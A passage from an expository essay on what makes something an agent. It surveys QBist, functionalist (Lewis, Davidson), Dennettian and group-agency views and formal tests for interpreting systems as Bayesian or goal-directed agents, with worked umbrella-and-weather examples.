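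*QBism, Polishing Some Points* rejects any treatment in which one party is a "super-observer" and the other a "zombie". A user can call something a person and still assign it the same kind of quantum state she would assign to an atom. *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics* (2026) argues that recognising the friend as an agent does not, by itself, seem to be enough to remove the paradox. It is enough only if "agent" has its QBist meaning of someone whose quantum states just are her personal probabilities. Recognising her as an agent then means accepting that she can have a state of her own. The paper treats this dependence on QBism as a strength, but someone with a different concept of agency can't use the solution without adopting the rest of the view.

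*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is less favorable to QBism. It argues that agency requires a "preferred basis", a privileged set of alternatives in terms of which a system behaves classically. Physicists usually attribute such a basis to decoherence, in which a system's interaction with its surroundings suppresses quantum effects. QBists give decoherence no fundamental role, since for them it describes only how someone's expectations change. They can reply that they never set out to derive agents from quantum states. But if the argument is right, Wigner's friend must meet a condition that QBism's definition of an agent doesn't mention.

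Experimenters have begun to face the problem too. In extended versions of the thought experiment, physicists derive limits on the correlations between several observers' results by assuming, among other things, that each observed result is a fact for everyone. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond those limits. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) points out that any such experiment tests these assumptions together with a condition for what counts as observing. It proposes agency as the condition and uses the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as taking in information through sensors and affecting its surroundings through actuators. A function describes the agent's behaviour by mapping its history of perceptions to its actions.

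Such a function, written out in full, is a look-up table. The paper does not claim that its three toy agents, which differ in how they use what they observe, are equivalent to human observers. But they count as friends in Wigner's sense under the textbook definition, while anyone who accepts Fuchs's definition will want to know whether the result matters to the agents.

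## Functionalist definitions of belief, desire and agency

Personalists offer decision theory as advice and so leave the agent undefined, but functionalists hope to use the theory to define what an agent is. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, other mental states and behaviour. A credence in rain is a state that plays the role such credences have in decision theory, and an agent is anything whose states fill all the roles in the theory.

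This seems to make the definitions circular again, because the role of a credence involves utilities and vice versa. David Lewis found a way to define all the terms at once, using an idea from Ramsey about scientific theories.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In his account, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they learn what the names mean from the story, because X, Y and Z are the people who did these things. If the guests then find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

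The same steps work for mental terms. Here is a toy psychology with only two states.

1. State the theory as one claim: "Dark clouds make the walker believe that it will rain. A chill makes her want to stay dry. The belief and the desire together cause her hand to close on the umbrella and lift it, and neither does so alone."
2. Replace the mental terms with variables: "Dark clouds put the walker into state x. A chill puts her into state y. Together x and y cause her hand to close on the umbrella and lift it, and neither does so alone." Call this T[x, y].
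3. Claim that exactly one pair of states satisfies T[x, y]. (Ramsey's version claims only that at least one pair does.)
4. Define the belief as the x of that pair and the desire as the y.

If a physiologist finds that clouds trigger one kind of brain activity, a chill triggers another, and the two activities together move the hand, the first activity is the belief and the second is the desire. The definition isn't circular because it refers to clouds, chills, hands and causes, but not to mental states.

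The toy theory is much too easy to satisfy, though. Suppose a light sensor closes one switch when the sky darkens, a thermometer closes another when the air cools, and a motor wired through both switches lifts an umbrella. If the theory covered machines as well as walkers, the closed switches would be a belief and a desire. In the theory, x and y also differ only in what causes them, which hardly captures the difference between believing and wanting.

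If the functional definition is based on a longer theory, fewer things count as agents. Lewis would use all the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows, and he regards decision theory as a systematic statement of their core. The resulting theory would include, among other things, the claims that perception changes credences roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and that credences and utilities together cause whichever behaviour has the highest expected utility. Dennett's lectern fails this causal requirement. Some assignment of credences and utilities always makes staying put its best choice, but it has no inner states that respond to evidence and cause its behaviour.

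### Movements or actions

The method breaks the circle only if the words left over in step 2 don't assume an agent, so the toy theory says that a hand closes on an umbrella, not that the walker takes it. Similarly, Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, counts the movement of someone's fingers as "raw behavior", but not the signing of a cheque, which depends partly on the person's intentions.

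The theory can then define action. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends Lewis against his critics, places intentions between attitudes and movements. An intention to raise one's hand is a state that typically makes the hand go up and typically results from beliefs and desires that favour raising it. If someone carries off an umbrella only because its strap has caught on their coat, no such intention caused them to take it, so taking it isn't an action.

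Elliott proposes to treat options in the same way, by working them out together with the agent's beliefs instead of listing them beforehand. This may make interpretation too easy, because an interpreter could describe anyone as an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that she can do only the thing she then does. Her behaviour would always have the highest expected utility because it would be her only option. Elliott replies that a person with a normal history of evidence and reasonable starting beliefs wouldn't be so certain. This is a good reply for people, but the lectern fits the description of an option-fatalist perfectly. It doesn't count as an agent because it has no states that are sensitive to evidence.

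If a functionalist theory describes outputs as hand movements, it applies only to things with hands, which rules out companies, but if it allows outputs of any kind, it applies to too much. Ned Block, who pressed this objection in the 1970s, imagined a rich man who takes over a country's economy and arranges its flows of money to match the pattern of somebody's mental states. Functionalists need a description of outputs between these two, and "action" would be the natural one if they could use it.

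### From physical facts to Karl's beliefs

"Radical Interpretation" (Lewis 1974) starts with a man called Karl. We know everything about him as a physical system, including how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the rest. He isn't proposing a method for psychologists, who never have that much information.

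He lists six constraints on an acceptable interpretation. Two of them concern beliefs and desires directly:

- Rationalisation: Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up, then of all the ways he might have moved, raising it should have had the highest expected utility, or tied for it.
- Charity: Karl should believe and want what he ought to, by our lights. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life. Some way of learning from evidence, and some set of basic values, should lead approximately to our attitudes from our history and to Karl's from his.

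The other four concern language. For instance, Karl should want to avoid saying his word for "a lion is here" unless there is a lion. Lewis would first work out Karl's attitudes, treating his speech as another kind of behaviour, and then work out what his words mean.

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that this project depends on a representation theorem and that no existing theorem is suitable. A theorem with weak axioms doesn't settle what Karl's credences are. Ordinary people don't satisfy stronger axioms, and richer frameworks need facts about Karl's mind that the interpreter can't derive from the physical facts.

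Elliott answers that Lewis never needed preferences alone to determine beliefs. How Karl would behave after receiving different evidence also matters, not just how he would choose from different menus. Suppose Karl is cycling and meets another cyclist on the wrong side of the path. He would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist swerve, and he would rather carry on than stop. If he found that he couldn't change lanes, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. An observer who inferred his original preferences from that choice would wrongly conclude that he ranked stopping above carrying on. Karl may also be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because of how he would behave if he saw a red nose.

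Evidence and behaviour together still don't determine an agent's attitudes. Karni's two walkers, with credences of 0.5 and 0.8 in rain, would behave alike however much evidence about the weather they received. Lewis accepted that many different attitudes can fit the same evidence and behaviour, and in later work he chose among them by judging which are reasonable. If both walkers have seen rain on half of all days, the interpretation with a credence of 0.5 is better. Such judgements also rule out a basic desire for a saucer of mud as unintelligible.

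This seems right for Karl, who is human like his interpreters. It's less clear what counts as reasonable for a creature with a very different life, such as a bacterium, which might have some use for mud.

Lewis was confident that good constraints would leave no serious ambiguity. He said that if someone proved that two different interpretations of Karl both fitted perfectly, this would only show that some constraints were missing. That reply makes his claim hard to test, and he admitted it was a matter of faith by calling it a "credo".

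### Davidson and preferred sentences

Donald Davidson brought language into his account much earlier. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) points out that an interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker can't know her beliefs in detail either, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Credences and utilities pose a similar problem in decision theory, because they jointly explain a choice. In later work, Davidson addressed both problems in what he called a unified theory of thought, meaning and action.

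Davidson took Jeffrey's theory and replaced its propositions with sentences the interpreter doesn't yet understand. The basic evidence is that a speaker would rather have one sentence true than another. The interpreter first tries to use a pattern of such preferences to identify the speaker's word for "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or".

Jeffrey's formula makes this possible because it constrains how an agent can rank a sentence and its negation. In the earlier umbrella example, "it rains" had a desirability of 4 and "it does not rain" had a desirability of 9. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, "it rains or it does not" has a desirability of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5. A sentence and its negation always rank on opposite sides of such a trivial truth, unless all three are equally desirable. "Not both A and A" means "not A", so applying an expression for "not both" to A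 and A must give a sentence that ranks on the opposite side from A, with the same exception. This must hold for every sentence A, and the expression must also produce other patterns for pairs of different sentences.

Once the interpreter has identified the speaker's logical words, Jeffrey's theory yields credences and desirabilities for the speaker's sentences. The interpreter can then assign meanings on which most of the sentences the speaker is confident in are true, which is Davidson's version of the principle of charity.

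The starting point assumes that the speaker has a language and that the interpreter can tell which of her noises are sentences. Preferring one sentence to be true rather than another is also an attitude, even if the interpreter can detect it before knowing what the sentences mean. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find even that puzzling, because a speaker might choose a sentence because she believes it rather than because she wants it to be true.

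The weakness of Jeffrey's uniqueness result also affects the translation. In their example, one credence function assigns a speaker a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, while a second function that fits her preferences equally well reverses the numbers. If she holds true whatever she gives more than 0.5, she holds a different sentence true under each function, so the interpreter will assign different meanings to her words depending on the function.

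Davidson's theory therefore explains how to interpret something that is already a speaker with preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought only humans have the attitudes needed for agency, because these attitudes require language. Lewis's order has the advantage of leaving open whether creatures without language have beliefs.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we assume that it is rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what those beliefs and desires favour. For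 example, we can predict that a chess computer will take an unguarded queen without knowing anything about its circuits or its program.

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. An agent is then any system for which the stance works, as long as it adds something to the predictions we could already make. (Later sections cover the formal versions of this test.)

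A system can be predictable in this way even if nobody tries to predict it, just as a lock can be easy to pick even if nobody tries to pick it. Critics who object that this definition makes agency depend on the observer are therefore wrong if they mean that something is an agent only while somebody treats it as one.

A better version of the objection concerns the observer's abilities. Dennett himself imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle and so don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. A woman answers the phone and asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martians could predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they would be astonished that the human could do it without one. Dennett says they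 would be missing a pattern. The husband could take any of several roads or buy the wine in any of several shops, and the particles would move differently each time, but the bottle would still arrive.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a record shows whether a walker took her umbrella on each of 1,000 days. A complete list needs 1,000 bits (yes-or-no answers). Someone who already has the weather forecasts might instead use the rule "she takes it when the forecast is rain" and list the 20 exceptions. If the rule takes 50 bits to write down and each exception takes about 10 bits to locate, this description needs about 250 bits.

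But another description can be equally good. A more complicated rule, which adds that she dislikes carrying an umbrella to work, might take 200 bits and have only 5 exceptions, for the same total of 250 bits. Under this rule, she has an extra desire and makes 5 slips rather than the 20 she makes under the simpler one. Dennett accepts that both patterns can be real and that there may be no further fact about which desires she has.

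His reply therefore answers the charge that agency depends on the observer, but it doesn't give each agent one true set of attitudes. It also leaves open how much compression is enough. Lewis wanted more than a pattern, since he held that a belief has to be among the causes of the behaviour it explains. In *Reduction of Mind*, he calls himself a realist who identifies mental states with physical states, in particular neural ones, though he isn't sure whether that makes him a functionalist.

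### Block's machine

In 1981, Block described a machine that illustrates the difference between a pattern in behaviour and its causes. A judge tests the machine by typing messages to it for an hour. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in that time, and programmers have stored all those in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints its next line.

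The machine gives sensible answers to everything, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to its programmers. If he is right, intelligence cannot be defined purely as a capacity to produce sensible outputs, and a purely behavioural definition of belief seems to fail for the same reason.

Nobody could build the machine, because the list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block answers this objection by saying that a definition should cover possible cases as well as actual ones. That is a fair answer to someone who offers a definition, but an observer can still use behaviour as evidence, since anything of ordinary size that converses this well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

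The machine meets Dennett's criterion because a description in terms of beliefs and desires is far shorter than the list and predicts the machine's side of the conversation better than any other description of practical length.

Lewis's theory requires inner states with the right causes and effects, so whether it excludes the machine depends on how finely it divides those states. As Elliott explains, Lewis often treated a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as one state. New evidence turns this state into another, and each state causes the behaviour that is best given those beliefs and desires. Similarly, each message from the judge moves the machine to a new place in its list, and each place causes the next line. If the lines are the ones a rational speaker would produce, the places seem to fit the role of whole belief-and-desire systems.

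To exclude the machine, a functionalist has to require that the system have separate states for beliefs and desires. Suppose a walker has ten possible beliefs about the weather and ten possible desires about her walk. With separate states for each, 20 states can produce the right behaviour for all 100 combinations, whereas a lookup table needs 100 entries. Changing the walker's belief about rain would change her behaviour in a sensible way whichever desire she had, but changing one entry in the table would leave the other 99 as they were. One could test for this difference in how the systems work by making such changes.

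A definition of agency should not require a very specific organisation, however. The post *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* notes that people usually imagine a system that lists every possible state of the world, updates the probability of each, and averages utilities over them all. No human brain could do that. The post describes a system that needs less computation because it is built from small, reusable causal models. A bird flying past an office window is not evidence about the price of petrol, so the system leaves that part of its model unchanged. When choosing between two dishes for lunch, it calculates only the difference in expected utility between them, not the expected utility of its entire future with each. Both systems would behave in the same way, but a definition that admitted only the first would exclude people.

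The same post describes a case that is almost the reverse of Block's, a machine with the inner organisation of a Bayesian agent but no useful outputs. An engineer could build an agent that believes it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and wants there to be as many "gliders" (small moving shapes) as possible. The engineer could then connect it to a light sensor and a motor in an office. Its predictions would mostly be wrong and it would do nothing interesting, but the post counts it as a valid Bayesian agent. Dennett's criterion admits Block's machine but probably not this one, while a criterion based on inner organisation alone admits only this one. Lewis's constraints would also exclude it if its states never had their usual relation to its surroundings, although an engineer who knew what the parts normally did might still call those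 states beliefs.

### Groups as agents

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by specifying how things should be, and the capacity to process both and to act on its environment when the two don't match. The definition requires this inner organisation but doesn't require it to be made of any particular material. Their simplest example is a small robot that watches cylinders on a table and sets them upright when they fall over.

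A group can meet these conditions too, but voting on every question isn't enough. Suppose three members of a walking club have to decide whether a path will flood. They all agree that it will flood if and only if heavy rain is coming and the drain is blocked.

| | Heavy rain is coming | The drain is blocked | The path will flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
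| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure that treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule gives complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of consistent individual judgements.

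The club can avoid the problem by voting only on the rain and the drain, and working out the rest from those votes. It will then conclude that the path will flood, and will cancel the walk, even though two of its three members think the path won't flood. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the club's belief as its own and not as shorthand for what most of its members believe.

Averaging credences avoids this inconsistency, since an average of probability functions is also a probability function. But it can make a group's preferences differ even more sharply from its members'. Suppose one plan gives the first member a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the second member 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The first member has a credence of 0.9 in rain, and the second has a credence of 0.1. Another plan gives each of them 6 whether or not it rains. Both members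 prefer the first plan, which has an expected utility of 9 for each. If the group averages their credences and utilities, the first plan has an expected utility of only 5 and the other has 6, so the group chooses a plan that neither member prefers.

List and Pettit's conditions don't require a group to have experiences, so they avoid the difficulty that QBists had with teams. But the three conditions alone don't seem to exclude a thermostat, which has a state that depends on the temperature, a setting, and a switch. List and Pettit can say that a thermostat is a very simple agent, as McCarthy did. Someone who wants to exclude it will have to add something like Bennett's unity condition.

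### Rough fits

People violate the axioms of decision theory, so no real person exactly fits the role it describes. Lewis's method allows for this. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, the story is not strictly true of anyone, but the guests still know who Y is. Mental terms likewise name whatever comes closest to satisfying the theory, provided that it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. Lewis also replaces the claim that all the platitudes are true with the weaker claim that most of them are, so the definition still works if a few are false.

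Elliott stresses that Lewis's standard isn't the ideal Bayesian. Everyday psychology already includes the idea that people forget things, reason badly and act against their interests. Suppose a walker who hates getting wet reads a forecast of rain and leaves her umbrella behind. An interpreter who made her as rational as possible might decide that she secretly wanted to get wet. A better interpreter would conclude that she forgot the umbrella. On this view, someone can be an agent without maximising expected utility, so decision theorists can advise agents who fail to do so.

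A theory of inner organisation can also explain why people make particular mistakes. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* suggests that an agent would store the value of useful things to avoid recalculating it each time. If the walker decided that her umbrella was useless because it was broken, and then had it repaired, she might keep leaving it at home until she thought about it again. Her stored value would no longer match her goals, but the rest of her decision-making may still work as decision theory says.

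The harder question is how close the fit must be. Lewis says that a near fit is hard to analyse but easy to understand, and for people it usually is, since nobody doubts that they have beliefs. But when it is disputed whether something is an agent, the answer depends on how close a fit is required, which the method does not specify.

Some individuals don't fit even roughly. A completely paralysed person may have beliefs and desires that never cause movement. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he had stated the problem of Karl in an "unduly individualistic" way. The relevant role is the one a state typically plays in others of Karl's kind. The paralysed person's states count as beliefs because states of the same type guide movement in other people. The same answer covers someone who is indifferent between all outcomes but still thinks rain more likely than snow.

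The appeal to kinds works well when the kind is obvious. A person, however, belongs both to the human species and to narrower groups in which a state's typical role might differ, so somebody has to choose which group counts. If a creature is the only one of its kind, there are no others to compare it with, so only its own behaviour and inner workings can show whether its states are close enough to beliefs and desires.

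## Testing whether a system can be read as a rational agent

Lewis and Dennett left an observer to judge how well a system fits decision theory. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and others have tried to replace that judgement with a mathematical test. They ask whether an observer who already knows exactly how a system works can attribute beliefs and goals to it without contradiction. Their work on "as-if" agency describes what it takes to treat a system as an agent and leaves open whether real agency requires anything more. McGregor and colleagues think that a theory of as-if agency should cover thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important.

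### Attributing beliefs to internal states

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) begin with a machine whose current internal state and input determine the probability of each next state. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies a model of the world, made up of hypotheses and the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The observer also supplies an interpretation map, which assigns every internal state a probability distribution over the hypotheses. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input can take the machine from state y to state y′, updating the distribution assigned to y on that input by Bayes' theorem gives the distribution assigned to y′.

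One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and tracks only the difference between their counts. Suppose the machine is a dial that moves up one notch after a rainy day and down one notch after a dry day. An observer interprets the dial as working out whether it is in a wet town, where it rains on 75 per cent of days, or a dry town, where it rains on 25 per cent. The observer interprets position k as the dial having a credence of 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ) that it is in the wet town.

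| Dial position | Credence in "wet town" (rain on 75% or 25% of days) | Credence in "wet town" (rain on 90% or 10% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At position 1, the credence in "wet town" is 0.75. If it then rains, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of (0.75 × 0.75)/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, and the dial moves to position 2, which stands for 0.9. If the day is dry instead, the credence should fall to 0.5, and the dial moves to position 0, which stands for 0.5. The dial also agrees with Bayes' theorem at every other position, so the interpretation is consistent. If the observer had assigned 0.8 to position 2 and changed nothing else, the interpretation would have been inconsistent.

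The last column gives a second consistent interpretation of the same dial, under which the two towns differ more and each rainy day is stronger evidence. Position 1 stands for a credence of 0.75 on one interpretation and 0.9 on the other, and no experiment on the dial could show which is right. An observer could also use the same numbers for hypotheses that aren't about towns, such as which of two biased coins was tossed to produce the inputs. There is also a trivial interpretation with only one hypothesis, in which every position stands for a credence of 1. Virgo and colleagues accept that an interpretation is partly the observer's choice, but they leave open the possibility that wider facts, such as a designer's intention or a history of natural selection, might favour one.

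### Consistent beliefs can be false

The test depends only on how the dial works, not on the weather. If someone carries the dial to a town where it rains on half of all days, or drips water on its sensor every morning, the interpretation remains consistent, although both of the dial's hypotheses are now false. The dial can also be wrong about the structure of the world. On this interpretation, it treats each day's weather as independent of the day before, but rain often comes in long spells.

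The test deliberately requires a system's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, because a creature that reasons well in one environment may end up in another. This also distinguishes the approach from early versions of the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that takes the system's model from its actual surroundings. The engineer's machine that believed it lived in the Game of Life could also pass this test, although most of its predictions were wrong.

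Consistency can be surprisingly easy to achieve. A real dial has end stops, so suppose this one runs from −2 to 2 and stays at 2 if it rains again. The first interpretation now fails, because another rainy day should raise the credence from 0.9 to about 0.96, and the dial can't show this. But an observer can replace the hypotheses with "it always rains" and "it never rains". Position 0 then stands for a credence of 0.5 in each, positions above 0 for certainty that it always rains, and positions below 0 for certainty that it never does. A rainy day at position 2 leaves the dial where it is, as it should. A dry day at position 2 had a credence of zero, so Bayes' theorem gives 0/0 and doesn't determine the new belief. Virgo and colleagues call such an input "subjectively impossible" and let the machine do anything after it, so the dial is consistent even if it keeps moving between certainty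 and doubt. They suggest that a stricter definition could add conditions for such cases.

The definition is very demanding in another respect. Suppose that, after any input, the dial could move from any position to any other or stay where it is. At least one input must have a positive credence, and after that input Bayes' theorem allows only one posterior. Since the dial might land anywhere, the observer has to assign that posterior to every position, so only a trivial interpretation is possible. This is true however small the probabilities are, so a dial with a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping to each position would lose all its interesting interpretations, although nobody using it would notice the difference. Physical devices are rarely free of noise, so a test for real systems would need to allow for approximately Bayesian updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that someone could develop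 such a test.

### Adding actions and goals

The dial has beliefs on this interpretation, but it doesn't do anything. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the test to machines with outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of choice over time in which the true state is hidden. For each hidden state and action, it specifies the probability of each next state and sensor reading, and the reward. A solution gives, for every possible belief about the hidden state, the action with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

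A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must stand for beliefs that update by Bayes' theorem, taking the machine's own actions into account, and its output in each state must be the best action given that state's belief.

Suppose the dial controls an arm that hands the walker her umbrella at position 0 or above and leaves it in the stand at positions below 0. The observer uses the first interpretation, with rain on 75 or 25 per cent of days, and the rewards from the earlier umbrella table, except that a comfortable walk is worth 6 instead of 8. Handing over an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the best action is the one with the higher expected reward that day.

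| Dial position | Credence in rain tomorrow | Keep umbrella in stand | Hand over umbrella | Arm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.30 | 7.00 | 6 | Keep |
| −1 | 0.375 | 6.25 | 6 | Keep |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 6 | Hand over |
| 1 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 6 | Hand over |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 6 | Hand over |

The arm always takes the best action, so the interpretation is consistent. If someone rewired it to do the opposite, the observer could multiply all the rewards by −1 and conclude that the machine wanted the walker to be uncomfortable. An arm that handed over the umbrella only at even positions would be harder to explain. As the credence in "wet town" rises, the difference between the two expected rewards changes at a constant rate, so the better action can switch only once. The observer could still explain this arm by setting every reward to zero, which makes every action equally good.

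Biehl and Virgo also give an example in which the machine has to plan ahead, taken from Edward Sondik's work on POMDPs in the 1970s. Its internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the credence that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It performs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m is 0.5, the machine performs action 2 and then receives one of two signals. Signal 1 raises m to 0.648 and signal 2 lowers it to 0.12, as Bayes' theorem requires. If signal 2 then arrives again, m falls to about 0.105 and the machine switches to action 1.

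Sondik's problem assigns costs to actions, and action 1 has the lower immediate cost whenever m is below 0.2. So when m is between 0.1188 and 0.2, the machine chooses the action that costs more now, because it leads to lower costs later. An observer who looked only at immediate costs would wrongly think the machine was making mistakes.

### An agent as a pair

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the pair of a machine and its POMDP an agent. The dial and arm therefore form one agent with the observer's weather model and a different agent with another model. Under this definition, we ask which interpretations a machine has instead of whether it is an agent.

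This definition of "agent" answers one complaint about representation theorems, because the descriptions of Karni's two walkers belong to different pairs. But it is odd for most other purposes. If someone promises to return an umbrella, we hold the person responsible, and we don't treat her as a different agent when we change our minds about what she believes.

Before the test begins, the observer must also specify which part of the world is the machine and which of its interactions are inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge this and present their definition as an example of what an answer could look like. They do not claim that all agents are rational, or even that all agents have beliefs and goals.

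The actions in an interpretation can even be imaginary. Under the first condition alone, an observer can interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the weather, though its internal states must change as if it did. The second condition rules this out by identifying the POMDP's actions with the machine's actual outputs, but it doesn't require those outputs to have the effects the machine supposedly believes they have.

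### Environments with a success signal

The interpretations so far depend on what is inside the machine. In two companion papers, McGregor, timorl and Virgo consider only its behaviour, as Dennett did.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe a system as a "transducer". A transducer gives a probability for each output the system might produce next. After an output occurs and an input arrives, it becomes another transducer, which describes the system's behaviour from then on. A machine that counted rainy and dry days separately and handed over the umbrella whenever it had counted at least as many rainy days as dry ones would be the same transducer as the dial and arm, because it would always do the same thing. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur.

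A "policy" is a transducer that turns sensor readings into actions. A "teleo-environment" is a transducer that turns actions into sensor readings and, at each step, may also emit a success signal, which the system doesn't receive. The goal attributed to the system is for success to occur at least once, and a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy makes this more likely. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there. This attribution again doesn't depend on the system's real environment.

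A teleo-environment combines a belief and a goal in one object, and the theory offers no way to separate them. By contrast, inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a system's goal from its behaviour, usually when the environment is already known.

### Updating as if success had not occurred

An observer who has attributed a teleo-environment to a system must update it as the system acts and receives readings. McGregor and colleagues show that conditioning on those actions and readings by Bayes' theorem may not be enough. The observer may also have to condition on the fact that the system has not yet succeeded, even though the system hasn't observed this.

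In their example, the system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on the first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors can't tell X from Y. On the second step, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y.

| Second action | Chance of success on the second step | Chance of success at least once |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

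The system should choose B, even though it is probably in X. If it is in X, it has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing, so its choice matters only in Y. An ordinary Bayesian who wanted to succeed on the second step would instead choose A, because X is more likely. The observer concludes that the system should choose B by conditioning on the absence of success, which rules out X. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the goal attributed to the system affects how its attributed beliefs change.

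The observer can also get the same behaviour by altering the environment at the start so that success can occur only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then gives a credence of 0.9 in X, but the system has nothing left to gain in X, so B is still the best action. Under this attribution the system thinks Y unlikely, whereas under the earlier one it is certain that it is in Y. Both attributions are permissible and fit every choice the system makes, as with Karni's two walkers.

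The proof that value-laden filtering always works is by contradiction. Suppose a policy is optimal today but, after some possible history without success, a better way of continuing exists. A policy that copies the original until that history occurs and then switches to the better continuation would have a higher overall chance of success, so the original was not optimal. This result explains why a system that always acts optimally can be treated as if it updated its beliefs by something close to Bayes' theorem, whatever goes on inside it.

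### Every system passes

Every system is optimal in at least one teleo-environment. In the environment that McGregor and colleagues call "doom", success never occurs. Every policy therefore has a success probability of zero and is optimal, even one that acts at random. An observer can always say that a system believes its situation is hopeless, so its actions don't matter.

Savage excluded a similar case with P5, which says that an agent can't be indifferent between all acts. We could likewise require the system's policy to be uniquely optimal, meaning it does better in the attributed environment than any other policy. This excludes the doom environment unless the system has only one possible action. But McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

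We can show why every deterministic policy qualifies by considering an environment that encodes what the policy would do after every history.

1. At each step it sends every possible sensor reading with equal probability.
2. At each step it also gives success with a probability of ½, independently of the reading.
3. If the system ever does anything that the policy would not have done, the doom environment replaces this one from the next step on.

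A system that follows the policy gets a new 50 per cent chance of success at every step, so the probability that it eventually succeeds is 1. Any different policy has a positive probability of deviating after some possible history. There is a positive probability that this history occurs, the system deviates, and it has not succeeded by the end of that step. In that case it never succeeds, so its overall probability of success is below 1.

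For example, suppose the walker always takes her umbrella, and the readings are forecasts of rain or dry weather. A second walker does the same, except that she leaves her umbrella behind on the third day if the first two forecasts are both for rain. Two rain forecasts have a probability of ¼, and the probability of no success in the first three days is ⅛. The second walker therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of never succeeding, while the first walker has none.

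The environment must make every reading possible and leave success uncertain at every step. If some reading were impossible, policies that differed only in what they did after it would have the same chance of success. The same would be true of policies that differed only after a history that guaranteed success.

Random policies can't be uniquely optimal, because a random policy is a mixture of other policies. Suppose the walker tosses a coin each day to decide whether to take her umbrella. Her chance of success is an average of her chances under more definite plans. At least one of those plans must do at least as well as the average, so her policy can't be the only optimal one.

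### What the result excludes

The uniqueness requirement misclassifies some systems. McCarthy's thermostat meets it, and so does Dennett's lectern if we give it the options of staying and moving. So does a computer hard-wired to follow a look-up table, which Fuchs had said is not an agent. A person with any real randomness in her behaviour fails it, even if she only tosses a coin when she can't decide.

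McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It limits how far an observer could recognise systems that pursue goals by watching their behaviour. If pursuing a goal means being optimal for some teleo-environment, every system does it, and if it means being uniquely optimal, the only distinctive feature is determinism.

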